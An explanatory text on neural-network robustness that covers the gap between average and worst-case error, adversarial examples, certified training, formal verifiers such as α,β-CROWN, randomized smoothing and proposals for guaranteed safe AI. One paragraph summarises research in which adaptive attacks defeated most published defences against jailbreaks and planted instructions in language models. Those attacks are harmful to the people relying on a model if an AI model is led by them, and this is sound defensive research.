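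However, a law about averages cannot rule out rare failures. Even the training that the central flow describes can diverge while the flow continues smoothly, so someone who relied on the flow to certify a large learning rate would miss the most important failure. Simon and colleagues expect their mechanics to break down in many small, handcrafted or otherwise special cases, and they accept this in exchange for a simple picture. That trade-off is reasonable for a scientist, but a safety engineer has to worry about the special cases.

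Even a perfect forecast of the average loss cannot rule out rare failures. The central flow also treats the loss as a black box. It can predict the path of the weights but, as Cohen and colleagues point out, it does not explain how the sharpness penalty affects what the network learns.

A law could in principle predict how often rare failures occur, as well as average performance. Relying on it would require either observing enough of those failures to check the prediction or having a reason to trust the law beyond the range of the data. Even then, the predicted frequency would apply only under the test conditions. An attacker searches for failing inputs instead of drawing them at random, so that frequency would not limit how often the attack succeeds.

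## Average error, worst-case error and robustness

A network's average-case error is its error averaged over the data distribution, and its worst-case error is its largest error over a stated set of inputs. The average-case error can be tiny even when the worst-case error is as bad as possible. Robustness often depends on the worst case, but held-out tests and scaling laws measure the average.

### Three kinds of robustness

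Robustness always refers to a stated set of changes. Write f for the network, x for an input and y for its right answer.

- Small changes: f is robust at x to changes of size ε if f(x + δ) = y for every δ no larger than ε. The size of δ can be its length or, in most work on images, the largest change to any single number. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs at which this holds.
- Distribution shift: the examples met in use come from a distribution Q instead of the training distribution P. The network is robust to the shift if its population risk under Q is still low.
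- An adversary: someone who wants f to fail picks any input from a permitted set, and f has to be right on the whole set. If the set contains only small changes to x, this is the same requirement as for small changes. For a language model, the set may contain any text that a user can type.

Random camera noise counts as a distribution shift, because one can average over it. A network can perform well under random noise of a given size and still fail on a deliberately chosen change of the same size.

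### A wrong answer near almost every input

Suppose an input consists of 3,072 independent, normally distributed numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. A classifier gives the wrong answer exactly when s, the sum of these numbers divided by √3,072, is above 2.33. Since s is also normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the classifier is wrong on about 1% of inputs.

Adding 0.084 to every number raises s by 4.65. The classifier then misclassifies any input that started with s above −2.33, which is 99% of inputs. So the classifier is 99% accurate on average, but nearly every input is very close to one it gets wrong. If each number moves up or down by 0.084 at random, the changes largely cancel, s typically moves by only 0.084, and the error rate stays at about 1%.

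Arranging the errors differently would not help. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about the normal distribution, no region with a probability of 1% is farther from the other inputs than a half-space like this one. For any classifier with a 1% error rate on this distribution, at least 99% of inputs, whose typical length is 55, therefore lie within a distance of 4.65 of an input it misclassifies. Cutting the error rate to one in a million increases that distance only to 7.1.

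The argument does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and photographs are not normally distributed. But the argument means that a low average error cannot by itself establish robustness, and that lowering the error further may improve robustness very little.

### Accuracy at every input

A learner could rule out such failures by getting close to the right output everywhere. The theory-to-practice gap of Grohs and Voigtlaender described how slowly the largest error falls as samples are added, but not how many samples a particular task needs. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, supply explicit numbers. Their target is itself a ReLU network, with d inputs, L layers of at most 3d neurons and weights no larger than c. The learner knows all this, has unlimited computing time, and may choose where to sample the target,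 without noise. To guarantee an error of at most 1/1,024 at every input, it needs at least

2^d × c^(dL) × (3d)^(d(L−2))

samples. For d = 15, c = 2 and L = 7, this is about 10^160, far more than the number of atoms in the universe, although the target has only about 11,000 weights.

The proof relies on the same kind of spike as the theory-to-practice gap. A small network can produce such a spike in a place that the samples miss. With 15 inputs, a grid with four cells along each side has 1.07 billion cells, so a billion samples leave some empty.

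The curse of dimensionality returns when the error must be small at every input. The number of samples needed then grows exponentially with the input dimension d, whereas for the same targets the number needed for a small average squared error grows only polynomially.

The figure of 10^160 depends heavily on the size of the permitted weights. If they are all 2, the output can reach about 10^13, so an error of 1/1,024 is a very strict requirement. If instead the squares of the weights in each layer add up to at most 4, as do the squares of the added constants, the theorem requires about 10^16 samples for an error of 1/1,024, but only about five for an error of 0.01. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender acknowledge that, with strong limits on the weights, the exponential growth appears only at very small errors.

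They also found a gap between average and worst-case error in ordinary training. A network trained on 1,000 samples of a wavy function with one input had an average error of 0.0028 but a largest error of 0.19, nearly 70 times as much. In 8,640 further runs, they trained networks to imitate other networks with one or three inputs, and worst-case errors again clearly exceeded average ones. In the case they plotted, narrow spikes between the samples caused the gap.

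The theorem shows that every learner fails on at least one target, but whether failure is typical remains open. It also assumes that the learner is given only the target's architecture and the limits on its weights. A learner that is also told the target is a polynomial of degree below m, for instance, can recover it exactly from m samples. A classifier needs only the right sign, so it can tolerate a sizeable error wherever its output is far from zero.

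### Perfect scores without stability

Even a network that is right on every training and test example may be unstable at those same examples. In *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (2023), Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues prove this with a construction that is easy to follow for 100 inputs:

1. Half of the examples belong to class 1. They lie at the corners of a box, so each of their 100 numbers is +0.1 or −0.1. The other half belong to class 0, and each has at least one number beyond ±0.2. All examples have length 1.
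2. One network answers "class 1" exactly when all 100 numbers are between −0.1 and 0.1. It needs 200 hidden neurons, one for each limit, and it classifies every example correctly.
3. Every class 1 example lies exactly on a corner of the region that this network accepts. A small random change keeps it inside only if all 100 numbers move inwards, which has a probability of 2^−100. Practically any small change therefore alters the answer.
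4. A second network uses limits of ±0.15. It also classifies every example correctly, and no change of length below 0.05 alters any of its answers.

With a probability above 99.9%, at least 48% of the examples in a sample of 10,000 belong to class 1, so the first network is unstable on nearly half of the data. The two networks have the same weights, and their added constants differ by only 0.05. Multiplying all the weights and constants by 0.001 leaves every answer unchanged and reduces this difference to 0.00005. It also divides the slope of the output before the final yes-or-no step by 1,000, so neither small weights nor a gentle slope guarantees stability.

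The theorem's last part concerns checking whether a network is stable. If there are 30 inputs instead of 100, and one of the 2^30 corners lies on the edge of the second network's larger box, an example comes from that corner about once in two billion draws. A check of a million examples will almost certainly miss that corner and find the network stable at every example tested. Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues conclude that minimising the risk would require certifying the network on a data set whose size grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

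That conclusion matters most when there is an adversary. A failure this rare adds almost nothing to the risk if nobody chooses the inputs, but an adversary who knows the network can choose an input from the corner where it fails.

The data are also artificial, since nobody has shown that photographs lie exactly on a network's decision boundary. The theorem proves that the unstable network exists, but not that training finds it. The theorem uses a loss that depends only on the final answer, so the loss is zero for both networks. The logistic loss depends on the raw output, which is exactly zero for class 1 examples in both networks, so the loss on those examples is 0.69, the same as for guessing. Training would lower this loss by raising the output for class 1, which would also move the boundary away from those examples, though not necessarily far enough.

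Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues suggest adversarial training as a possible remedy. Engineers train the network on copies of the examples, each altered within a permitted distance to give the highest loss. This could favour the second network over the first, but checking every permitted change takes an overwhelming amount of computation when there are many inputs.

### Stable networks that training cannot reach

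In that example, the stable network was the same size as the unstable one. In *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021), Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić construct tasks in which every network of a given size is inaccurate or unstable, while a larger network is accurate and stable.

In these tasks, the correct label alternates between 0 and 1 in stripes along the first input, and the stripes become narrower towards zero. The second input also identifies the label, because it is zero for one class and a tiny positive number for the other. A small network can classify every point correctly by amplifying the second input, but a tiny change to that input then makes it fail. Without the second input, the network would have to classify points by their stripe. Along a line, the output of a network with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU neurons has at most 101 straight pieces, so its predicted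 label can switch at most 101 times. On 1,000 points with alternating labels, it gets at least 449 wrong. Fitting all the stripes requires a larger network, and the size required grows with the number of stripes in the data.

This limit applies to any method that keeps the network's size fixed, including adversarial training, and more data can make the problem worse. But the construction needs very narrow stripes. The thousandth is about a millionth as wide as the input's range, whereas a pixel with 256 levels changes in steps of 1/255 of its range. The stable network can withstand only changes smaller than its narrowest stripes, which are much smaller than the changes robustness usually refers to. The journal version of the paper (2025) says that the theorem does not rule out solving instability, but that doing so will require a change of method.

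The network's failure does resemble a real one, because networks can rely on clues that predict the answer well but are easy to disturb.

A second theorem in the paper concerns algorithms that can read the training inputs to any accuracy they request, but never exactly. For every such algorithm, even a randomised one, there are training sets that some network of the chosen size fits perfectly, but for which the algorithm fails, with probability arbitrarily close to one half, to compute that network's outputs. The proof uses the same striped points. A small network can fit the data if the clue in the second input is tiny but not zero, but no network of that size can if the clue is exactly zero. An algorithm with approximate inputs cannot always distinguish the two cases. This obstacle is less relevant to digital photographs, because their pixels are whole numbers, which a computer reads exactly.

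In *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, Colbrook, Antun and Hansen studied a more practical task, in which a network reconstructs a medical image from fewer measurements than the image has pixels. They prove that some well-behaved families of such problems have sharp limits on the accuracy that algorithms can achieve. In one family, for example, networks accurate to five digits exist, but no algorithm can compute them with a probability above one half. An algorithm can compute networks accurate to four digits, but it may need arbitrarily many training examples, while three digits take only one.

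They also found conditions that remove the difficulty. An algorithm can build a provably stable network if the measurements clearly distinguish between images of the expected kind, as they do under conditions typical of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). The network's error falls exponentially with the number of layers, down to a level set by noise and by how well the image fits the expected pattern. But if two clearly different images produce almost the same measurements, a network that reconstructs both accurately must be unstable, because a tiny change in the measurements has to change the reconstructed image a lot.

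The medical case also shows why averages can mislead. According to Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, the organisers of a 2019 MRI reconstruction challenge reported that networks with good scores on standard image-quality measures could miss small, medically relevant abnormalities. Stability alone would not solve this, since a network trained on pictures of ellipses was quite stable but almost entirely washed out a kind of detail that was not in its training set.

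### What robust learning costs

Robustness to small changes around typical inputs is a weaker requirement than accuracy everywhere, and it need not take exponentially many examples. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) calculated how many examples it takes in a simple model of two overlapping classes.

Suppose that each example has 10,000 inputs and a label y, which is +1 or −1. Each input is y or −y plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 5. The pattern of signs is the same for every example, but the learner does not know it. Multiplying one training example by its label gives a noisy copy of the pattern. A linear classifier that uses this copy as its weights gets more than 99.9% of new examples right, because it combines weak evidence from 10,000 inputs.

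An adversary who can change each input by 0.5, a tenth of the noise, makes this classifier wrong almost every time. The same attack would rarely succeed if the classifier's weights were the true pattern. The noisy weights are much larger than the true ones, and the adversary can exploit the noise in each weight. Averaging over more examples reduces the noise, and about ten examples are enough for 99% robust accuracy. With 100 million inputs and noise of 50, one example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, but robust accuracy takes about 500 examples.

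Schmidt and colleagues proved that, in their model, every learning method needs extra data to be robust, and the data needed grow roughly as the square root of the number of input variables. This growth is significant, but much slower than the exponential growth in the theorem about accuracy at every input.

Robustness may also require a larger network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered models that fit n noisy labels more closely than the noise would allow without memorising some of it. For a model with p parameters and d inputs, they proved that the steepest slope must be at least of order

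√(nd/p)

About n parameters can be enough to fit n data points, but fitting them with a function whose slope stays bounded takes about n × d parameters, where d is the dimension of the data. The proof is a counting argument. In many dimensions, the output of a function with a gentle slope is nearly constant over most inputs, so any one such function is extremely unlikely to match random noise in n labels. A model therefore needs many parameters to represent enough of these functions for one to match.

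For CIFAR-10, n × d is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 150 million. The small Inception network from the random-label experiment has 1.6 million weights, so its slope would have to be at least about 10, ignoring constants. But the theorem assumes that the data spread out in all d dimensions. If the relevant number of dimensions is closer to 26, the highest estimate by Pope and colleagues, n × d falls to 1.3 million. The law also gives only a necessary condition, so a network with enough parameters can still be unstable.

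### How robust trained networks are

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures robust accuracy on standard image collections. For CIFAR-10, an attack may usually change each colour value by at most 8 of 255 steps. The leaderboard tests every network with the same set of automated attacks, called AutoAttack, and outside researchers can add attacks tailored to a particular network (*RobustBench*, 2020). The entries below come from a copy of the leaderboard stored in April 2026.

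| Training | Extra generated images | Accuracy on unchanged images | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, 2018 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial, 2020, larger network | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Adversarial, 2021, same architecture as 2020 | 1 million | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| Adversarial, 2023, same architecture as 2020 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
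| Adversarial, 2024, still larger network | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The ordinary network correctly classifies nearly 95% of the unchanged test images, but for every one of them the attacks find a nearby image that it gets wrong. The instability that the theorems describe therefore occurs in practice, whether or not their constructions explain it. Adversarial training greatly reduces this instability. The improvement with more images and larger networks is consistent with the results of Schmidt and colleagues and of Bubeck and Sellke, but it is not a clean test of either because the training methods also changed.

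*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the 2024 network in first place. The network misclassifies about 6% of test images when they are unchanged, and about 26% when they can be slightly altered to cause an error. The task is also easy, with ten categories and small images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the best RobustBench entry has a robust accuracy of 42.66%.

These figures are upper limits on the true robust accuracy, because a better search might find failures that the known attacks missed. One network scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to that network lowered the figure to 73.10%. The figure for an older defence fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. A lower limit requires a certificate, which is a proof that no permitted change alters the answer.

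Robust networks also tend to make more mistakes on unchanged images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. Where the accuracy of an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture was known, the robust networks were less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The 30 robust ImageNet networks classified an average of 73.1% of unchanged images correctly, and 46.7% when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 4 steps. These gaps describe current methods and do not prove that robustness must reduce accuracy, since one classifier in the model of Schmidt and colleagues is almost perfect both with and without an attacker.

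For language models, no simple limit such as 8 steps of colour separates small changes from large ones, and an adversary can usually write whatever they like. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences meant to stop users or planted text from making a model misbehave. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. A defence that stops a fixed list of attacks may therefore offer little protection against an attacker who studies it.

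### Equal test scores, different behaviour

A classifier can fail in use without an adversary. Suppose that two clues, s and t, both equal the right answer in all the training and test data. A linear classifier that predicts the sign of as + bt, with a and b positive, has a perfect test score whichever weight is larger, so these data give no basis for preferring a classifier with a larger a to one with a larger b. If a new scanner then makes t random, the classifier is still always right if a is larger than b, but wrong half the time if b is larger.

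In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification. They trained dozens of copies of a standard image network on ImageNet, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies were almost equally accurate on the ordinary test set, but their accuracy varied much more on some kinds of degraded images, such as pixelated ones. The accuracy of networks that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina also varied more when the photographs came from a type of camera missing from the training data.

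A proof of convergence to a global minimum would not remove this variation, because it does not determine which minimum training reaches. Nor would a bound on the generalisation gap, since all the copies already do well on the original distribution. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing networks directly on the conditions that matter in use, so someone must decide beforehand which cameras, patients or kinds of damage the network has to handle.

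## Proving robustness of one trained network

A certificate can rule out every successful attack within a given set of inputs, whereas a failed attack leaves open that another will succeed. A trained network is a fixed formula, so anyone who has its weights can analyse which outputs it can produce over the whole set. This analysis does not depend on how training found the weights, so it needs none of the theorems described as missing in premises 1 and 2.

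A verifier is a program that looks for certificates, which most often concern robustness to small changes around one input.

### Interval bounds by hand

The small network that decides whether two inputs agree has two hidden neurons, h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, −x₁ − x₂), and its output is h₁ + h₂ − 1. A positive output means "yes". Suppose that each input may change by up to 0.4. Interval bound propagation replaces every number by a range and carries the ranges through the network one operation at a time:

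| Quantity | Around the input (1, 1) | Around the input (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| x₂ | 0.6 to 1.4 | −1.4 to −0.6 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 1.2 to 2.8 | −0.8 to 0.8 |
| h₁ | 1.2 to 2.8 | 0 to 0.8 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0 to 0.8 |
| output | 0.2 to 1.8 | −1 to 0.6 |

The output is always positive around (1, 1), so a few additions are enough to prove that the network answers correctly for infinitely many inputs. The right answer around (1, −1) is "no", but the range reaches 0.6, so the method does not certify the network there.

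The network is correct there too. h₁ reaches 0.8 only when x₁ + x₂ is 0.8, and h₂ reaches 0.8 only when the same sum is −0.8. At most one of the two neurons is on at a time, so the output never exceeds −0.2. Interval arithmetic treats the two ranges as independent, so it can certify (1, −1) only for changes below 0.25, although the true limit is 0.5. In a deep network, the excess width from one layer widens the ranges that enter the next, so the final range is often far too wide to prove robustness.

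### Linear bounds and case splits

A better method keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. For z between −0.8 and 0.8, max(0, z) never rises above the straight line ½z + 0.4. Writing s for x₁ + x₂, this gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (½s + 0.4) + (−½s + 0.4) = 0.8

The two terms in s cancel, so the output is at most −0.2 and the certificate holds. The line still leaves some slack, since at z = 0 its value is 0.4 and the neuron's output is zero. The slack doesn't change the result here, but it adds up over many layers.

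When the bounds are too loose, the verifier can split the problem into two cases, one where a chosen neuron's weighted sum is positive and one where it is negative. The neuron is exactly linear in each case, so it has no slack. The verifier drops every case in which the bound proves the property and splits the rest again, a procedure called branch and bound. Here a single split would have let even the interval method prove the property. If s is positive, h₂ is zero and the output is at most 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and by symmetry the same bound holds if s is negative.

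The program α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, combines the two ideas. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the program uses graphics processors to compute linear bounds, tunes them by gradient ascent, and incorporates the assumptions of each case into the bounds. For small networks, it can also pass the problem to a general-purpose optimiser.

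Each split can double the number of cases, so 30 neurons that might be either on or off can produce about a billion cases. Neurons that stay on, or stay off, over the whole input set need no split. One set of test problems contains networks rewritten to compute the same function with more neurons that can switch. The rewriting doesn't change whether the property holds, but it makes the property harder to prove, and α,β-CROWN settled only 78% of these problems in time. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends on the network's weights as well as on the function they compute.

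### Exact verification and its worst case

If the splitting runs to the end, it gives either a proof or a counterexample for a ReLU network. Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that this could work on networks built for practical use. Their algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It treats a neuron's weighted sum and its output as separate variables, which may at first violate the ReLU relation. It repairs the violations one at a time and splits a neuron into two cases only when repeated repairs fail.

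Their test case was ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It consists of 45 networks, each with 300 hidden neurons and five inputs, including the distance between the two aircraft and their speeds. One property to be proved is that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2025 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a time limit of about two minutes per problem.

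Katz and colleagues also proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property. The proof converts a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. Each true-or-false variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. For a condition such as "A or B or not C", a neuron computes max(0, c − a − b), which is 1 when the condition fails and 0 when it holds. For each input a, further neurons compute a − max(0, 2a − 1), which is zero only if a is exactly 0 or 1. Some input makes all these values zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network could solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

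Like the hardness of training a three-node network, this concerns the worst cases. The 2025 competition included 100 puzzles of this kind, with up to 100 variables, and three verifiers solved them all.

### What verifiers can settle

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has run every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers run all the programs on rented computers of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 edition had 3,618 problems. The properties extend well beyond image robustness. Some require a database component's estimate to rise when its input rises. Others require a network's plan for a power grid to respect the limits of the lines, or predictions of an aircraft part's remaining life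 to stay in a sensible range.

α,β-CROWN came first in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025 its results on some of the problem sets were:

| Networks | Adjustable constants | Input numbers | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
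| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

It settled 2,575 of the 2,699 problems (95%) in the main part of the competition. That percentage overstates what the field can do, because 1,080 of the problems concern the tiny sentence classifiers. The results for the image networks understate it, because the proposers left out images that a simple method could already certify.

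The verifier's success depends on more than the network's size. It settled every problem for VGG16, the largest network, but some of those problems allow a change to only a single pixel. It left more than a third of the problems open for the vision transformers, which have about 1/2,000 as many constants, even though each colour value could change by only one step in 255. Their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and linear bounds capture such products poorly. These transformers are cut-down versions with two or three layers, and the language models behind chatbots are thousands of times larger than VGG16.

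### Certified accuracy

A network's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the answer. It is a lower limit on robust accuracy. Ordinarily trained networks usually have a certified accuracy near zero, so engineers use certified training, which lowers the loss on the worst output that the bounds allow. This favours weights for which the bounds are tight.

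Ladner and colleagues include networks that their proposer, Konstantin Kaulen, describes as state of the art. He ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, with up to 1,000 seconds per image:

| Images and largest change per colour value | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
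| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, wider network | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

For changes of 8/255, the verifier settled nearly every case, so the network's true robust accuracy on these images lies between 35.5% and 36.8%. A better verifier could raise the proven figure by at most 1.3 percentage points. The network itself is weak, probably because certified training lowers accuracy a great deal to make proofs possible. The best network on the RobustBench leaderboard withstands all known attacks of this size on 73.7% of the images, but nobody has proved its robustness.

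At 2/255, the verifier cannot determine either network's exact robust accuracy, which lies between 66.0% and 72.6% for the narrower network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one. The wider network may well be more robust, but it is harder to certify.

Certified accuracy extends to new images in the same way as any test score. With 10,000 test images, the 66.04% implies, with 95% confidence, a certified accuracy of at least 64.8% on new images from the same distribution. It does not guarantee robustness on every new image, as the rarely sampled corner in Bastounis and colleagues' construction shows.

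An operator can run the verifier on each input as it arrives, if there is time. Suppose an attacker has changed an image by at most ε, and the verifier proves that the network gives the same answer for every image within ε of the altered one. The original image is within that range, so the attack did not change the network's answer. The proof does not show that the answer is correct, because at that point there is no label to compare it with.

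### Errors in the proofs

A verifier is a large program and can have bugs. To look for them, the 2025 competition included 50 false properties whose counterexamples ordinary attacks seldom find. α,β-CROWN refuted all 50. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported 12 of them as proved, and CORA, which came fourth, reported 18. The competition gave both tools points for these incorrect results.

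On the CIFAR-100 networks, a tool called NNV reported proofs for 190 of 200 problems, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29. The two tools must therefore disagree on at least 19 problems, and one of the competition's two scoring rules counted exactly 19 of NNV's answers as wrong. The conflicts may come from a sampling method in NNV that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

Rounding is a subtler source of error. Most verifiers use a model of the network with exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds each result, and the order of operations varies between machines. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one type of hardware but not another. For 2026 the organisers fixed one reference version of the software and stopped accepting counterexamples that lay slightly outside the permitted inputs. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend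 on how a machine does the arithmetic. An engineer who needs a certificate for a particular device should therefore leave a margin for rounding error.

Trust is a more pressing question for vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, because its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Human inspection of every line is a poor basis for trusting software made this way. A better one, which Kaulen and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require each verifier to write out its proof. A much simpler program could then check the proof, regardless of how the verifier was written.

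### Certificates from random noise

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter (2019) took a route that works for networks of any size. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, they treat the network as a black box and certify a new classifier built from it. The new classifier adds normal noise of standard deviation σ to every input number, runs the network on many noisy copies, and returns the class with the most votes. If the top class wins with probability p, its majority survives every change to the input shorter than

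R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so that Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and changing the image by δ moves the cloud by δ. The winning class loses votes fastest if all the copies that voted against it lie beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, at distance σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the image in the direction of the move. (A half-space was also the worst case for a classifier with a 1% error rate.) Even then, the winning class's share of the vote is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ), which stays above one half until |δ| reaches R.

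With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 1.16, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, so a change of t to every value has length t × √150,528, or 388t. The certificate therefore covers changes of up to 0.003 to every value, which is less than 1/255. It also covers larger changes to fewer values, such as turning one colour value from 0 to 1.

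Nobody can compute p exactly, so the certificate is based on a sample and holds with a stated confidence. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used 100,000 noisy copies of each image. Even if the network assigns every copy to the same class, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.99993, which limits the certified radius to 3.8σ.

A larger σ gives a larger radius but also adds more noise to the image. To cover a change of 8/255 in every value of a 224 × 224 image, the radius must be 12.2. At p = 0.99 this needs σ = 5.2, about five times the range from black to white, and no network can recognise anything in an image with that much noise. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, so covering the same change needs σ = 0.75. That is still severe noise, but recognition may still be possible.

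Avrim Blum and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved that no other kind of noise can do much better. If noise is to guarantee robustness to a change of ε in every value, whatever the underlying network, its typical size per value must grow in proportion to ε√d, where d is the number of values. Aounon Kumar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion the same year and called it a curse of dimensionality, although the noise grows with the square root of d, not exponentially. These theorems limit certificates that use only the outcome of the vote, not verifiers that examine the weights, and they leave open whether robust networks exist.

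For changes of limited total length, smoothing still certifies far larger networks and images than exact methods can handle. In 2019 its certified accuracy on ImageNet was 49% for changes of length up to 0.5. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised it to 71% in 2022, in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, by passing each noisy copy through a separate network that removes noise. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the image, shifts each colour value by a third of one step on a 255-step scale.

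### The problem of stating the property

A certificate covers only what someone has specified mathematically. For ACAS Xu this is a mild restriction, because each of the five inputs has a physical meaning and "far away and much slower" can be written as a range of numbers. But nobody can write "every image that contains a pedestrian" as a condition on pixel values, because that condition would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector.

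The usual substitute is a set of small changes around labelled photographs. In one set of 100 problems from the competition, a robot's camera moves slightly while the robot identifies an object in a room. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of them, but the camera could move only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turn about 0.00025 of a degree.

Another substitute is to describe the set of images with a second network that generates them. In one example from the competition, a generator produces a picture of the road ahead from the distance to a car and four numbers that control the surroundings. The network being verified estimates the distance from the picture. Joining the two networks reduces the input from thousands of numbers to five, and the property to prove is that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. α,β-CROWN proved nine properties of this kind and refuted twelve.

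Such a proof covers a much more meaningful set of images than a ball around one photograph, but it covers only images the generator can produce, which may not include a real car with an unusual trailer. A refutation is also ambiguous, because the error may come from the generator placing the car at the wrong distance rather than from the network.

Robustness is harder still to specify for language. The competition's sentence classifiers decide, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the proposers reduced to 30, so that each sentence is a point in a 30-dimensional space. They reworded each sentence in several ways and drew a box around the resulting points. The property to prove is that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN refuted this property for 647 of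 1,080 boxes, but the point where the classifier fails may not correspond to any sentence. Even where the property is proved, another rewording may fall outside the box. The proofs also don't cover the language model that produced the numbers. There is no accepted formula for properties of a chatbot's own output, such as "gives no dangerous advice".

### Proving safety against a model of the world

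In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending proofs from a network's outputs to their consequences. They define a guaranteed safe system by three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

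A system that controls a car's brakes might have the specification that the car never hits the vehicle ahead. In the world model, full braking slows the car by at least 6 metres per second every second. From 20 metres per second, the car then stops within 20²/(2 × 6), or about 33 metres, so a verifier can prove that it won't hit a stationary vehicle if the controller always brakes fully at a greater distance than that. On ice, the deceleration may be only 2 metres per second every second, and the car needs 100 metres to stop. The car crashes even though the proof is valid, because the world model was wrong about the braking.

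*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* responds to this kind of worry by arguing that the model need not be complete, but should cover every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more than can really happen. This caution makes the model safer to rely on, but it can also make the guarantee too restrictive to be useful. In the example, the model could allow decelerations as low as 0.5. The proof would then hold on ice as well, but it would require 400 metres of clear road, which would make the car useless in traffic.

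Small working examples exist, including a set of competition problems about controllers for systems with two to six state variables. A small network marks a region of states as safe, and the verifier has to show that no state in the region breaks a constraint and that the controlled system never leaves the region. If both hold, the modelled system stays safe indefinitely when it starts in the region. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 problems, with six proofs and six refutations. In the drone problems from the table above, the model of the drone's motion is also a small trained network. The 68 proofs therefore apply to an approximation, and extending them to a real drone requires a separate argument.

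A general-purpose assistant differs in kind from a system with six state variables. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that proofs about the physical world can only cover rough approximations of it, and that for the gravest threats nobody has a suitable model or the measurements needed to apply one. Proving that a molecule is harmless, for instance, would require a model of the human body detailed enough to predict the molecule's effects, and proving that advice is harmless would require a model of the person who reads it.

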